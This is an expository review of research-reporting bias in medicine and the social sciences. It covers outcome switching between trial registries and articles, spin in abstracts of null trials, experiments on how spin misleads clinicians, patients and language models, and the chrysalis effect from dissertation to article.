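Specialists have since checked their own fields. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found a switched primary outcome in 23 of 101 trials (23%), and none of the 23 articles mentioned it. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, found discrepancies in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and liver trials (26.7%), none of them explained. The rate did not differ significantly across the four quarters of the journal impact-factor ranking, although they had expected leading journals to do better. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024), the primary outcomes in 26.6% of 466 articles did not match the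 registry at all, another 21% matched only in part, and four articles gave reasons.

The newest audits make more use of the registries' archives. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest registry versions of 54 trials. In 26 (48%), the investigators had made a major change to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or redefining one. Including smaller changes, they had made a substantive change in 51 of the 54. In 31 of those 51 trials, they recorded the changes after they had finished collecting the main data, and in 19 they did so after publication. In 46, they acknowledged the changes in neither the registry nor the article.

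The date of a registry edit doesn't show when investigators decided on the change. They may have settled on it during the trial, or written it into the protocol, and only updated the registry when the results were due. Many of the edits also add detail without replacing anything. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, studied 150 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, and had people check the definitions in half of them. Only 13% of the planned outcomes had a complete definition at the start, compared with 75% in the latest version. Investigators had also made bigger changes. A fifth of the 1,032 planned outcomes had disappeared from the latest version, and a third of the 1,260 outcomes in that version were new.

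Defining an outcome late can change a trial's result. If the plan names only "bleeding", the investigators can still choose after the trial what counts as a bleed. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one randomised trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio comparing bleeding in the two groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, where 1 means no difference, and the P value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Nobody showed that the trial's investigators had picked their definition for its result, but an auditor comparing only the names of outcomes would have found no discrepancy whichever definition they used.

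Ying and colleagues compared registry versions mainly to test whether language models could do the work. OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 correctly identified 96% of the missing outcomes and 98% of the added ones, at $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. Comparing registry versions is easier than searching a whole article, but the results suggest that auditors will soon not have to rely on samples of a few dozen trials.

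### Why the rates differ so much

An audit's result depends heavily on which version of the trial's plan the auditors use. Jones and colleagues found a median discrepancy rate of 41% in the six audits that used outcomes registered before the trial enrolled patients, and 26% in the 18 that used the registry entry as it stood at the time of the audit. The most likely reason is that some investigators later edit their registry entries to match the article. Jones and colleagues therefore consider 41% the more informative figure for measuring outcome switching.

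Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, traced the primary outcomes of 292 trials from German university medical centres through the registry's archive to the published article. In 120 trials (41%), the primary outcome in the article differed from the latest registry entry. In another 41 (14%), the two matched only because the investigators had changed the entry after the trial began. Primary outcomes had therefore changed in 161 trials (55%), and only two of those trials' articles reported a change.

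An audit that compares articles only with the final registry entry can miss many changes to outcomes. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) lists 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registry versions of 122 trials, but only nine between the last version and the article. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) used the final registry entry and found that primary outcomes differed in only eight of 45 trials (18%). That rate may be low more because of the choice of registry entry than because transfusion trials rarely switch outcomes.

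Auditors also disagree about what counts as a change. Holst and colleagues included small ones, such as a new time point or a more precise description. When they counted only outcomes that investigators had added, dropped, promoted or demoted, the rate fell from 55% to 23%. Changed time points were the most common discrepancy in Shang and colleagues' audit, accounting for 32 of the 76, so a stricter definition would have lowered their rate considerably. Auditors who apply the same definition can still reach different conclusions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.92 for Chen and colleagues but 0.46 for Holst and colleagues' comparison of registries with articles, partly because many articles did not make clear which outcome was primary.

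Every audit leaves out trials that can't be assessed, and these may be the worst ones. Chen and colleagues excluded 92 of 559 articles because the trial was registered after it ended, and another 74 because the registered primary outcome was missing or unclear. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, of which only 13 were registered in advance. Only four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched a single, unaltered registered one.

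The lowest estimates come from auditors who judged the risk of bias instead of counting discrepancies. Prieto and colleagues cite a review of 600 trials taken from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. The reviewers could find a protocol or registry record for only 123 of them. They judged that 110 of these had no risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome and six had a high risk. That is 5%, compared with the usual third, but it excludes the 477 trials with no record.

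The TARG group tested whether medical field, document type, registry version, disclosure or publication year explained why results varied between audits, and none clearly did. In their combined analysis, audits using the latest registry version found fewer discrepancies, as Jones and colleagues had thought, but the difference could have been due to chance. Auditors described their methods so incompletely that a real effect would have been hard to detect.

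Most of the audits suggest that outcome switching is at least as common in academic trials as in industry trials, despite industry cases such as Study 329. Of the nine audits in Jones and colleagues' review that compared funding sources, eight found no significant difference and one found fewer discrepancies in industry trials. The TARG group's pooled estimate and the sleep trials also point to less switching in industry trials, but Holst and colleagues found that industry-sponsored trials were more likely to have a discrepancy. These results don't rule out industry bias in other parts of a trial, such as the choice of comparison treatment.

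### Which way the changes lean

If researchers switch outcomes to rescue disappointing trials, the changes should tend to produce significant results. Auditors usually count a change as favouring significance if researchers introduced a significant primary outcome, or omitted or demoted a non-significant one. Pellat and colleagues added a rule for safety outcomes, where a non-significant difference makes the treatment look good.

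To apply these rules, an auditor needs to know how the original outcome turned out. If an article omits that outcome, it usually omits the P value too. Stoll, Lindner and colleagues (2023) had this problem with early pandemic trials in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*. Of 45 discrepancies, eight favoured the study's results, eight did not, and 29 could not be classified.

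The table shows four audits. The last column gives a range for the share of all discrepancies that favour significance. The low end assumes that none of the unclassified discrepancies do, and the high end assumes that all of them do. Stoll and colleagues counted individual outcomes, and the others counted trials.

| Audit | Discrepancies | Classified | Favoured significance | Possible share of all |
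|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues (2009) | 46 | 23 | 19 (83%) | 41–91% |
| Pellat and colleagues | 23 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 26–57% |
| Stoll and colleagues | 45 | 16 | 8 (50%) | 18–82% |
| Shang and colleagues | 76 | 56 | 32 (57%) | 42–68% |

Mathieu's 19 out of 23 is unusually high. Jones and colleagues found eight audits that examined direction, and the median share of switches favouring significant results was 50%. The TARG group pooled 24 audits with 671 discrepancies and estimated that between 49% and 66% favoured significance, with a prediction interval of 23% to 86%.

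Shang and colleagues' figure of 57% needs particular caution. They justified counting omitted outcomes as favourable by reasoning that these might well have been non-significant, since researchers tend to publish significant results. Omitted and demoted outcomes make up 15 of their 32 favourable cases. To the extent that they relied on this reasoning, they assumed part of what the audit was meant to test.

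If about 50% of outcome changes favour significant results, the switching could be strongly biased or not biased at all, because unbiased switching would not necessarily produce a rate of 50%. Suppose that 70% of the outcomes in a field are null, and that investigators omit and add primary outcomes without looking at the results. An auditor would count 70% of the omissions as favouring significance, because they removed a null outcome, but only 30% of the additions. The rate expected without bias therefore depends on how many outcomes are null and on the mix of omissions and additions, which the auditors seldom report.

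Significant outcomes are more likely to reach print than null ones from the same kinds of trials. Prieto and colleagues report that the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for significant outcomes as for null ones. They also cite a 2025 study of 287 trials in which significant outcomes were more than three times as likely to be reported. In an analysis of 13,238 completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, changes to the primary outcome after the trial ended were associated with significant primary results. This fits the idea that investigators switch outcomes after seeing the data, although a registry can't show what they had seen.

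Chen and colleagues studied the direction of switching by comparing effect sizes. The average treatment effect was 16% larger in trials that had changed a primary outcome than in trials that had not (confidence interval 4% to 27%). The gap remained after they adjusted for differences in the trials' design and funding. But when they excluded trials that compared more than two groups, it fell to 4%, which could easily have been chance. Because they were comparing different trials, they could not tell how large the effects on the abandoned outcomes would have been.

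However, in seven audits covering 405 studies, the TARG group found that studies with an outcome discrepancy were no more likely to report significant results than studies without one, and possibly less likely. Switching could still have turned many null results into significant ones. Investigators whose planned outcome was significant have little reason to replace it, so the studies with discrepancies probably began with more null results than the rest. Switching could have made many of those results significant without raising the group's share of significant results above that of the other studies.

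## How often are null results presented as successes, and are readers misled?

Researchers can use spin to make a null result look like a success without switching outcomes. Auditors have found spin in the abstracts of roughly half of trials with null primary outcomes, though the share varies by field and by what they count as spin. Experiments suggest that spin slightly raises medical researchers' opinion of a treatment and raises patients' opinion more. It seems to mislead readers least when the abstract plainly states that the main result was null.

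### The 2010 audit

Most later work on spin follows *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010). The researchers examined 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006 and kept the 72 that compared separate groups of patients, clearly identified a primary outcome and found no significant difference on it. Two readers then appraised each article with a standard form. Boutron and colleagues defined spin as reporting in which trial authors, "whatever their motive", presented the treatment as beneficial despite the null result or distracted readers from that result.

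Limiting the sample to null results made the coders' judgement easier. The main result was not significant in any of the 72 trials, so coders only had to decide whether a reader would come away knowing that. For a trial with a significant result, they would have had to decide how much enthusiasm the data justified.

| Part of the article | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
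| Results section of the abstract | 27 (38%) |
| Conclusions of the abstract | 42 (58%) |
| Results section of the main text | 21 (29%) |
| Discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Conclusions of the main text | 36 (50%) |

The sample was small, so the confidence interval around the 58% is wide (46% to 70%). Spin was more common in the abstract than in the matching parts of the main text, and readers often see only the abstract. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article.

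In a results section, authors usually spin by drawing attention to another comparison that reached significance. It may be a secondary outcome, a subgroup such as women, or an analysis restricted to patients who took the treatment as instructed. It may also be a comparison within the treatment group, showing that patients improved after starting treatment. Patients often improve on placebo too, as they did in Study 329, so this is weak evidence that the drug works. Authors seem to favour secondary outcomes. *Reporting quality and spin in abstracts of randomized clinical trials*, which covers trials of gum treatment and heart disease, found that nine of 14 abstracts focused on significant secondary outcomes.

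In the conclusions, authors may declare the treatment effective and leave out the primary outcome. They may also say that two treatments work equally well because the trial found no difference between them. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found spin in the abstract's conclusion in 44 of 78 acupuncture trials with null primary outcomes (56%). In 23 of those 44, authors claimed that acupuncture worked without taking the null result into account.

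Boutron, Dutton and colleagues also graded how severe the spin was. They rated it high if the authors expressed no uncertainty, called for no further trials, did not acknowledge the null result or recommended the treatment for use. *“Spin” in wound care research* reports that they found high spin in 33% of abstract conclusions, compared with 22% in its own sample of wound trials.

### A spun abstract and its replacement

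For a later experiment on readers, Isabelle Boutron, who led the 2010 audit, and her colleagues rewrote 30 abstracts of cancer trials to remove the spin. Yun and colleagues reproduce one of the original abstracts with its rewrite. The trial compared two drugs, called treatment A and comparator B to hide their names, in 400 women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The table paraphrases both versions.

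| | Published abstract | Rewritten abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the cancer progressed (primary outcome) | A was as effective as B (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = 0.43) | A was not more effective than B; same hazard ratio, interval and P value |
| Patients whose tumours responded | 17.5% on each drug | The same |
| Duration of response | Significantly longer on A; medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months | Significantly longer on A; no medians |
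| Patients who responded or stayed stable for 24 weeks | 42.2% on A, 36.1% on B; not significant | Left out |
| Time until treatment failed | Left out | 4.6 and 3.3 months; not significant |
| Deaths so far | Left out | 35.4% on A, 33.5% on B |
| Conclusion | A was at least as effective as B, with results slightly favouring A, and gives these patients another option | A was not more effective than B |

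The hazard ratio compares how fast the disease progressed on the two drugs. A value of 0.92 means it progressed at an 8% lower rate on A, but the confidence interval runs from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one. The trial therefore couldn't rule out that A was somewhat worse, so the published conclusion that it was "at least as effective" goes too far. The rewritten conclusion goes a little too far in the other direction, because A might have been a good deal better. A stricter conclusion would be that the trial didn't establish which drug was more effective. The experiments on readers often compare a version that leans towards the treatment with one that leans slightly against it, which may exaggerate the effect of spin.

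### How common spin is in other fields

Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 studies of spin, 31 of which measured how common it was. Five of them examined abstracts of randomised trials with null primary outcomes and found spin in a median of 60.5% (range 40% to 68%), so the 58% in the original audit was typical. Chiu and colleagues also combined eight audits that graded the severity of spin and found high-level spin in the conclusions of 141 of 474 abstracts (30%).

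Spin rates in single fields mostly fall between a third and two thirds. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in about a third of the abstracts in that field's five leading journals. It compares this with two earlier audits, one of which found spin in 65 of 116 psychiatry and psychology trials (56%). The other, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019), found it in the main text of 62 of 93 cardiology trials (67%). *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* covers trials designed to show that a new cancer treatment is not much worse than an existing one. It found spin in 33 abstract conclusions (63.5%), mostly at a low level.

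The most recent audits still find spin. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, from June 2026, covers 71 trials in a blood cancer. Authors used spin in 25 of them (35%), most often by calling a null result "encouraging" or describing a trend towards improvement. That rate is lower than in most earlier audits, but the field and the coders were different, so it is weak evidence of progress.

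The highest rates come from broader definitions. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, from February 2026, counts an abstract as spun if it omits adverse events, as 144 abstracts (90%) did. Leaving out harms can mislead patients, but it isn't the same as presenting a null result as a success. But the auditors also judged that 123 abstracts (77%) presented null primary outcomes as evidence of effectiveness, so the broad definition only partly explains the high rate.

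Another form of spin is to claim that a treatment caused an improvement when researchers did not assign treatments at random. Patients who received the treatment may differ from the others in ways that affect their recovery. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) developed a separate classification for such studies. Chiu and colleagues report that 53% of the 128 abstracts it examined used causal language that the design didn't support. The two audits of non-randomised trials in their review found spin of some kind in 46% and 84% of abstracts.

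Some spin is deliberate. Chiu and colleagues describe an internal email about a drug company's trials. Its subject line was "spinning Serpell", after the lead investigator of one trial, and its writer asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs". But when Chiu and colleagues combined seven audits covering 1,110 studies, they found no clear difference between industry-funded studies and the rest. The industry-funded studies were 1.08 times as likely to contain spin, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.34. The only factor that several audits linked to more spin was a null primary outcome.

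### How subjective is the judgement?

Coders identify spin by judging an author's wording, which is more subjective than checking a switched outcome against a document. To make these judgments more reliable, 27 of the 34 audits and similar studies in Chiu and colleagues' review used at least two independent coders, and 22 had the coders discuss their differences until they agreed. Only two hid the authors, funder or journal from the coders, who might otherwise expect spin from a drug company. Of the 23 teams that wrote their own assessment form, 11 tested it first.

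When coders resolve disagreements by discussion, the agreed answer doesn't show how much they differed at first. Chiu and colleagues give no figures for this initial disagreement in their review, and they describe the assessment of spin as inherently open to interpretation.

Careful readers would disagree about whether some conclusions are overstated. *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a trial of exercise for menopausal symptoms. The researchers who ran the trial concluded that they had strong evidence that exercise did not relieve hot flushes, but that it might slightly improve sleep, insomnia and depression. Shinohara and colleagues counted this conclusion as an overstatement because it claimed a partial benefit although the primary outcomes were null. Another reader might call it candid, because the researchers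 put the null result first and used the words "may" and "small" for the other effects.

Other cases are clearer. A 1986 paper on a trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) reported a P value of 0.10 on the primary outcome but concluded that the drug's effect was significantly greater than placebo's. Coders are more likely to agree about cases like this than about a hopeful remark on sleep. The 30% rate of high-level spin is therefore probably more reliable than the 60% rate of any spin, although coders also have to judge severity.

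### Half of the antidepressant trials

Audits of published articles can't show how much spin adds to non-publication and outcome switching. Researchers can measure all three together for antidepressants, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company submits each protocol before the trial starts, and FDA reviewers judge the result on the planned primary outcome. The FDA's files also cover trials that no journal published.

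Erick Turner and colleagues first compared the FDA's files with the journals in 2008, using 74 trials of 12 drugs. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and three were published accurately. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% in the FDA's files.

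de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs and separated the effects of each practice. The table follows their 105 trials, 52 of which the FDA had judged negative or questionable.

| | Trials a reader could find | Trials that looked positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials in the FDA's files | 105 | 53 | 50% |
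| After non-publication | 77 | 52 | 68% |
| After authors omitted or switched outcomes in 10 trials | 77 | 62 | 81% |
| After authors declared the drug effective in the abstracts of 5 more | 77 | 67 | 87% |
| After milder spin in another 6 | 77 | 73 | 95% |

Non-publication hid 27 of the 52 unsuccessful trials, more than the other two practices combined. Outcome switching disguised ten, and spin affected as many as 11. Authors stated unambiguously in only four of the 77 published trials that the drug had not beaten placebo. Six of the spin cases were milder, with remarks such as that the drug was at least numerically better. If those six are not counted as positive, 87% of the published trials looked positive.

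Switching and spin also affect different readers. A scientist who combines the published results of many trials in a meta-analysis will get the wrong answer if authors have omitted or switched outcomes, because the right numbers aren't in the articles. If authors have only spun their conclusions, the scientist can still use the numbers, but a doctor who reads the abstract probably won't. Null trials were also harder to come across, because other authors cited positive trials about three times as often (92 citations on average, compared with 32).

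De Vries and colleagues found a similar pattern in trials of psychotherapy, where there is usually no company with a product to sell. A meta-analysis had classed 49 of 142 papers (35%) as negative, but the trial investigators concluded in only 12 abstracts (8%) that the therapy was no better than the control. This evidence is weaker because no regulator holds the original plans, so de Vries and colleagues could not tell which outcomes were supposed to be primary.

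Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the trials were positive, the same share as for older drugs, and the companies published all 15 accurately. They also published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs. Six of the other eight were never published, and two appeared only in a joint article that pooled them, used a different method to account for patients who had dropped out, and reported the resulting significant difference in its abstract. With the planned method, even the pooled result would have been null (P = 0.27).

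Turner and colleagues also measured how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' effects. An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. For the older drugs, the effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the newer ones it was 0.29 and 0.24, so the exaggeration fell by half, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

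Turner and colleagues found no bias for the two newest drugs, but four drugs from a few companies are a small sample. The comparison is also better evidence about non-publication and switching than about spin, because it checked whether the result that authors put first agreed with the FDA's verdict. A paper can pass that check and still end with an optimistic conclusion.

### Experiments on readers

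SPIIN, the first randomised test of whether spin misleads readers, used the 30 cancer abstracts and their rewritten versions. Boutron's team recruited 300 clinicians, all of whom had run trials, written them up or reviewed grant applications, and randomly gave each clinician one abstract with or without spin. The two versions of each abstract differed in length by at most 25 words, and the team disguised the names of the treatments.

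The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives average ratings of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference of 0.71 points has a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be negligible or fairly large. Shinohara and colleagues express it as an effect size of 0.24. The clinicians also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, which suggests they noticed something wrong, but they still thought better of the treatment. Even with spin, the average stayed well below the middle of the scale, so most of them can't have been very impressed.

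Patients reacted more strongly to spin in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019). The trials included 900 members of an online patient community, nearly all of them patients. Each person read a real news story about a drug, either as published or with the spin removed. Ratings of the drug's likely benefit were 1.7 to 2.3 points higher with spin. But the researchers also added warnings to the rewritten stories, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells reach patients. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of adding spin and leaving out a warning.

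Shinohara and colleagues found no such effect in a similar trial in Japan. They emailed 7,040 primary care physicians and randomly assigned 622 of them to read one of five psychiatry abstracts, with either its original overstated conclusion or a corrected one. The two groups' ratings of the treatment differed by only 0.07 points. The table compares the five experiments. The effect sizes for the news stories are calculated using the spread of ratings in each group.

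| Readers | What they read | Difference on a 0–10 scale (95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians (SPIIN) | Abstracts of cancer trials | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) | 0.24 |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News of laboratory or animal studies | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) | 0.7 |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News of early trials without randomisation | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) | 0.7 |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News of later randomised trials | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) | 0.9 |
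| 622 Japanese physicians | Abstracts of psychiatry trials | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.42) | Close to 0 |

The two trials with doctors don't necessarily contradict each other, because their confidence intervals overlap and a true effect of 0.3 points would be consistent with both. If the effects do differ, the difference in readers probably doesn't explain it, since experienced trial researchers should be harder to mislead than primary care physicians. However, only 11% of the invited Japanese physicians responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in research.

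Differences in the abstracts are a better explanation. Boutron's team removed spin from every section, and some of the original abstracts had reported the primary outcome incompletely or not identified it. Shinohara and colleagues varied only the conclusions. If an abstract didn't give the primary result, they added it to both versions, so every physician could see that the treatment had failed on its primary outcome. The physicians evidently used this information, since they rated the overstated conclusions as nearly a point less valid than the corrected ones. Some of the overstatements were also mild, such as the one about exercise and hot flushes.

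In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) found a much larger effect, even though every reader saw the primary result. They invented a trial of two back pain drugs in which Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil. They wrote four versions of the abstract, with a P value of either 0.06 or 0.04 and with or without spin. The 297 people who completed the study, four fifths of them students, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Naranex was the better drug.

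| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| P = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |
| P = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |

The figures are medians. Spin made no difference when the result was significant, because readers already agreed as strongly as they could. When the result was null, spin moved them from complete disagreement almost to complete agreement. In the spun abstract, Jankowski and colleagues gave the P value of 0.06 and the confidence interval but never wrote that the difference was not significant. They wrote that Naranex had improved patients' scores, then described bigger benefits for women and for patients who took their medication. In the version without spin, they stated repeatedly that the differences were not significant.

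The Japanese and back pain trials suggest that readers can resist spin if the authors state the null result in words, and that a P value alone may not be enough. Nobody has tested this directly by varying only that sentence. Jankowski and colleagues also used a single made-up abstract with heavy spin, so spin in real abstracts probably has less effect. The readers of their neutral version also interpreted the evidence poorly. They completely rejected the idea that Naranex was better, even though the estimated benefit was the same in all four abstracts and a P value of 0.06 is only slightly weaker evidence than 0.04.

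Research experience may help readers notice overstatement. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, reanalysed the Japanese trial and found that 159 of 286 physicians (56%) gave the overstated conclusions a validity score below 5. The odds of doing so were about three times as high for physicians who had led clinical research, and about a third lower for every extra ten years in practice. But physicians who had led research also gave the accurate conclusions lower scores than other physicians did, so some of their advantage came from scoring more harshly in general. Physicians who had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine did no better than the rest.

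Spin in an abstract can reach patients through press releases and news reports, even though most patients never see the abstract. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* found that journalists mostly passed on what the researchers had written. Seventeen of the 41 trials had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of those the same spin appeared in the press release and news reports. Of the 24 trials with no spin in the abstract, only three had spin in the press release.

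### Language models as readers

People now also learn about research from summaries written by language models, and spin can skew the models' assessments too. Yun and colleagues gave the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts to 22 models and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. On average, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians were.

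Spin often skewed the ratings of language models that could detect it. When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models answered correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 97% of the time. But even among the models that scored above 80%, spin raised ratings more than it did among the clinicians.

Yun and colleagues then had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three of the models rated the treatment's benefit based on these summaries. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, which indicates that the rewriting had not removed it. No human readers rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown, but the news experiments suggest that it could be considerable.

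When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average gap between ratings with and without spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the models whether the abstract contained spin reduced the gap only to 1.94. One abstract, about a test used alongside a cervical examination, emphasised a benefit in women with mildly abnormal results. GPT-4o Mini rated the test 7 with spin and 3 without. With the two-step instruction, it gave ratings of 4 and 2.

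A gap between the two ratings isn't always a mistake. In the cervical example, the spun abstract reported the significant subgroup result, while the rewritten version reported the null result for all the women, so a model's ratings of the two were based on different facts. The gap was also smaller, at 1.99 points, in a second test with 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions for that test and may not have removed all the spin. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so these figures can't show how far a current model would be misled.

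### Language models as auditors

Models might also help to catch misreporting. To detect a switched outcome, an auditor has to decide whether an outcome in the article is the same as the one in the plan, and the wording often differs. For example, an article can acceptably call a planned measure of long-term blood sugar "glycaemic control", but an article that gives only systolic pressure when the plan was to report blood pressure leaves out the diastolic figure.

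Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested four small open models on 2,496 such pairs. The best result came from letting three models vote, which was right 90% of the time, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right about 79% of the time because most pairs didn't match. The models found 79% of the true matches, and 76% of the pairs they called matches were correct. Ajdovec and colleagues note that older models trained specifically for this task had done better, although on a somewhat easier set of pairs.

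These results probably understate what current models can do. Ajdovec and colleagues used small models, with at most eight billion parameters, in the 2024–25 academic year. The larger models in Ying and colleagues' study missed few of the changes between registry versions. But Ajdovec and colleagues gave their models outcomes that someone had already extracted from the articles. In a complete audit, a model would also have to find the outcomes in the full text and identify the one the authors treated as primary, which human auditors have found hard when articles are unclear.

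## Does the same thing happen in the social sciences?

Social scientists also drop disappointing results and add hypotheses after the fact. Their fields are a closer comparison for AI safety research than medicine. A clinical trial usually tests one treatment for one disease, often on a standard scale, and most journals and many governments expect a registered plan. Psychologists, political scientists and management researchers work with looser theories that seldom determine what to measure, so a single study can easily have a dozen outcomes. Until recently, few of these researchers recorded a plan. In *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, the TARG group searched for audits in any discipline up to December 2019 and found 89, all but two of which covered clinical trials or systematic reviews.

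Auditors therefore had to find other dated records of what researchers had intended. They have used doctoral dissertations, the questionnaires that researchers submitted to an American survey programme and, more recently, preregistrations. They often count hypotheses instead of outcomes, and call a hypothesis supported if its test was significant in the predicted direction.

### From dissertation to article

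Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues compared 142 dissertations in management and applied psychology with the journal articles that came from them. Retraction Watch's *The Chrysalis Effect* (2014) reports that 44.9% of the 1,978 hypotheses in the dissertations were statistically significant, compared with 65.9% of the 978 in the articles. O'Boyle and colleagues named this the chrysalis effect and traced it to authors who dropped non-significant hypotheses, added significant ones, reversed the direction of a prediction or altered the data, for instance by removing participants.

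*Questionable research practices among researchers in the most research-productive management programs* (Kepes, Keener and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 63 dissertations from 1994 to 2010. The dissertations were by researchers who later took posts in the ten American management departments that published most in leading journals. The table shows what happened to their hypotheses between dissertation and article.

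| Hypotheses | Number | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the dissertations | 2,070 | 36.7% |
| Dropped before publication | 1,719 | 31.7% |
| Kept, with the result in the dissertation | 351 | 61.3% |
| Kept, with the result in the article | 351 | 61.5% |
| New in the articles | 619 | 58.3% |
| All those in the articles | 970 | 59.5% |

Authors dropped most hypotheses of every kind, but they published 28.3% of the supported ones in articles and only 10.4% of the unsupported ones. Kepes and colleagues split compound predictions into parts, so a claim that five personality traits all raise job satisfaction counts as five hypotheses. A few long dissertations could therefore dominate the totals, but the gap also appears when each dissertation counts once. The median share published per dissertation was 25.8% for supported hypotheses and 8.2% for unsupported ones.

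The table also shows that nearly all of the rise from 36.7% to 59.5% came from which hypotheses authors dropped and added. Among the 351 hypotheses they kept, 22 went from unsupported to supported and 21 went the other way, which left the total almost unchanged. In O'Boyle and colleagues' sample, an unsupported hypothesis was 4.5 times as likely to gain support as a supported one was to lose it. In Kepes and colleagues' sample, the ratio was 1.7, with a confidence interval of 0.95 to 2.89.

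When authors collected more data between dissertation and article, eight of 35 unsupported hypotheses became supported, and only one of 38 supported hypotheses lost its support. These authors may have kept adding participants until a test was significant, a practice that Simmons and colleagues simulated. But a larger sample also makes a real effect easier to detect, so the pattern doesn't prove bias.

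The 619 new hypotheses make up 63.8% of those in the articles, and no article presented any of them as an afterthought. Kepes and colleagues call them "potentially HARKed" because some authors may have thought of a new hypothesis without looking at the results. For 14 dissertations, the articles used the same data on the same topic but kept none of the hypotheses. A dissertation might predict, for example, that M changes how strongly X affects Y, while the article might predict that X affects Y through M. Both theories are plausible, and an author who has already analysed the data can see which one fits. Even without those 14, 55.4% of the article hypotheses were new. The share was higher in the eight most prestigious journals (69.7%) than in the others (53.2%).

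A dissertation is an imperfect record of what a student planned, because the student finishes writing it after seeing the data and may already have dropped or reworded some hypotheses. The comparison misses any such changes. These figures also describe researchers at the start of their careers, and the dissertations are now old.

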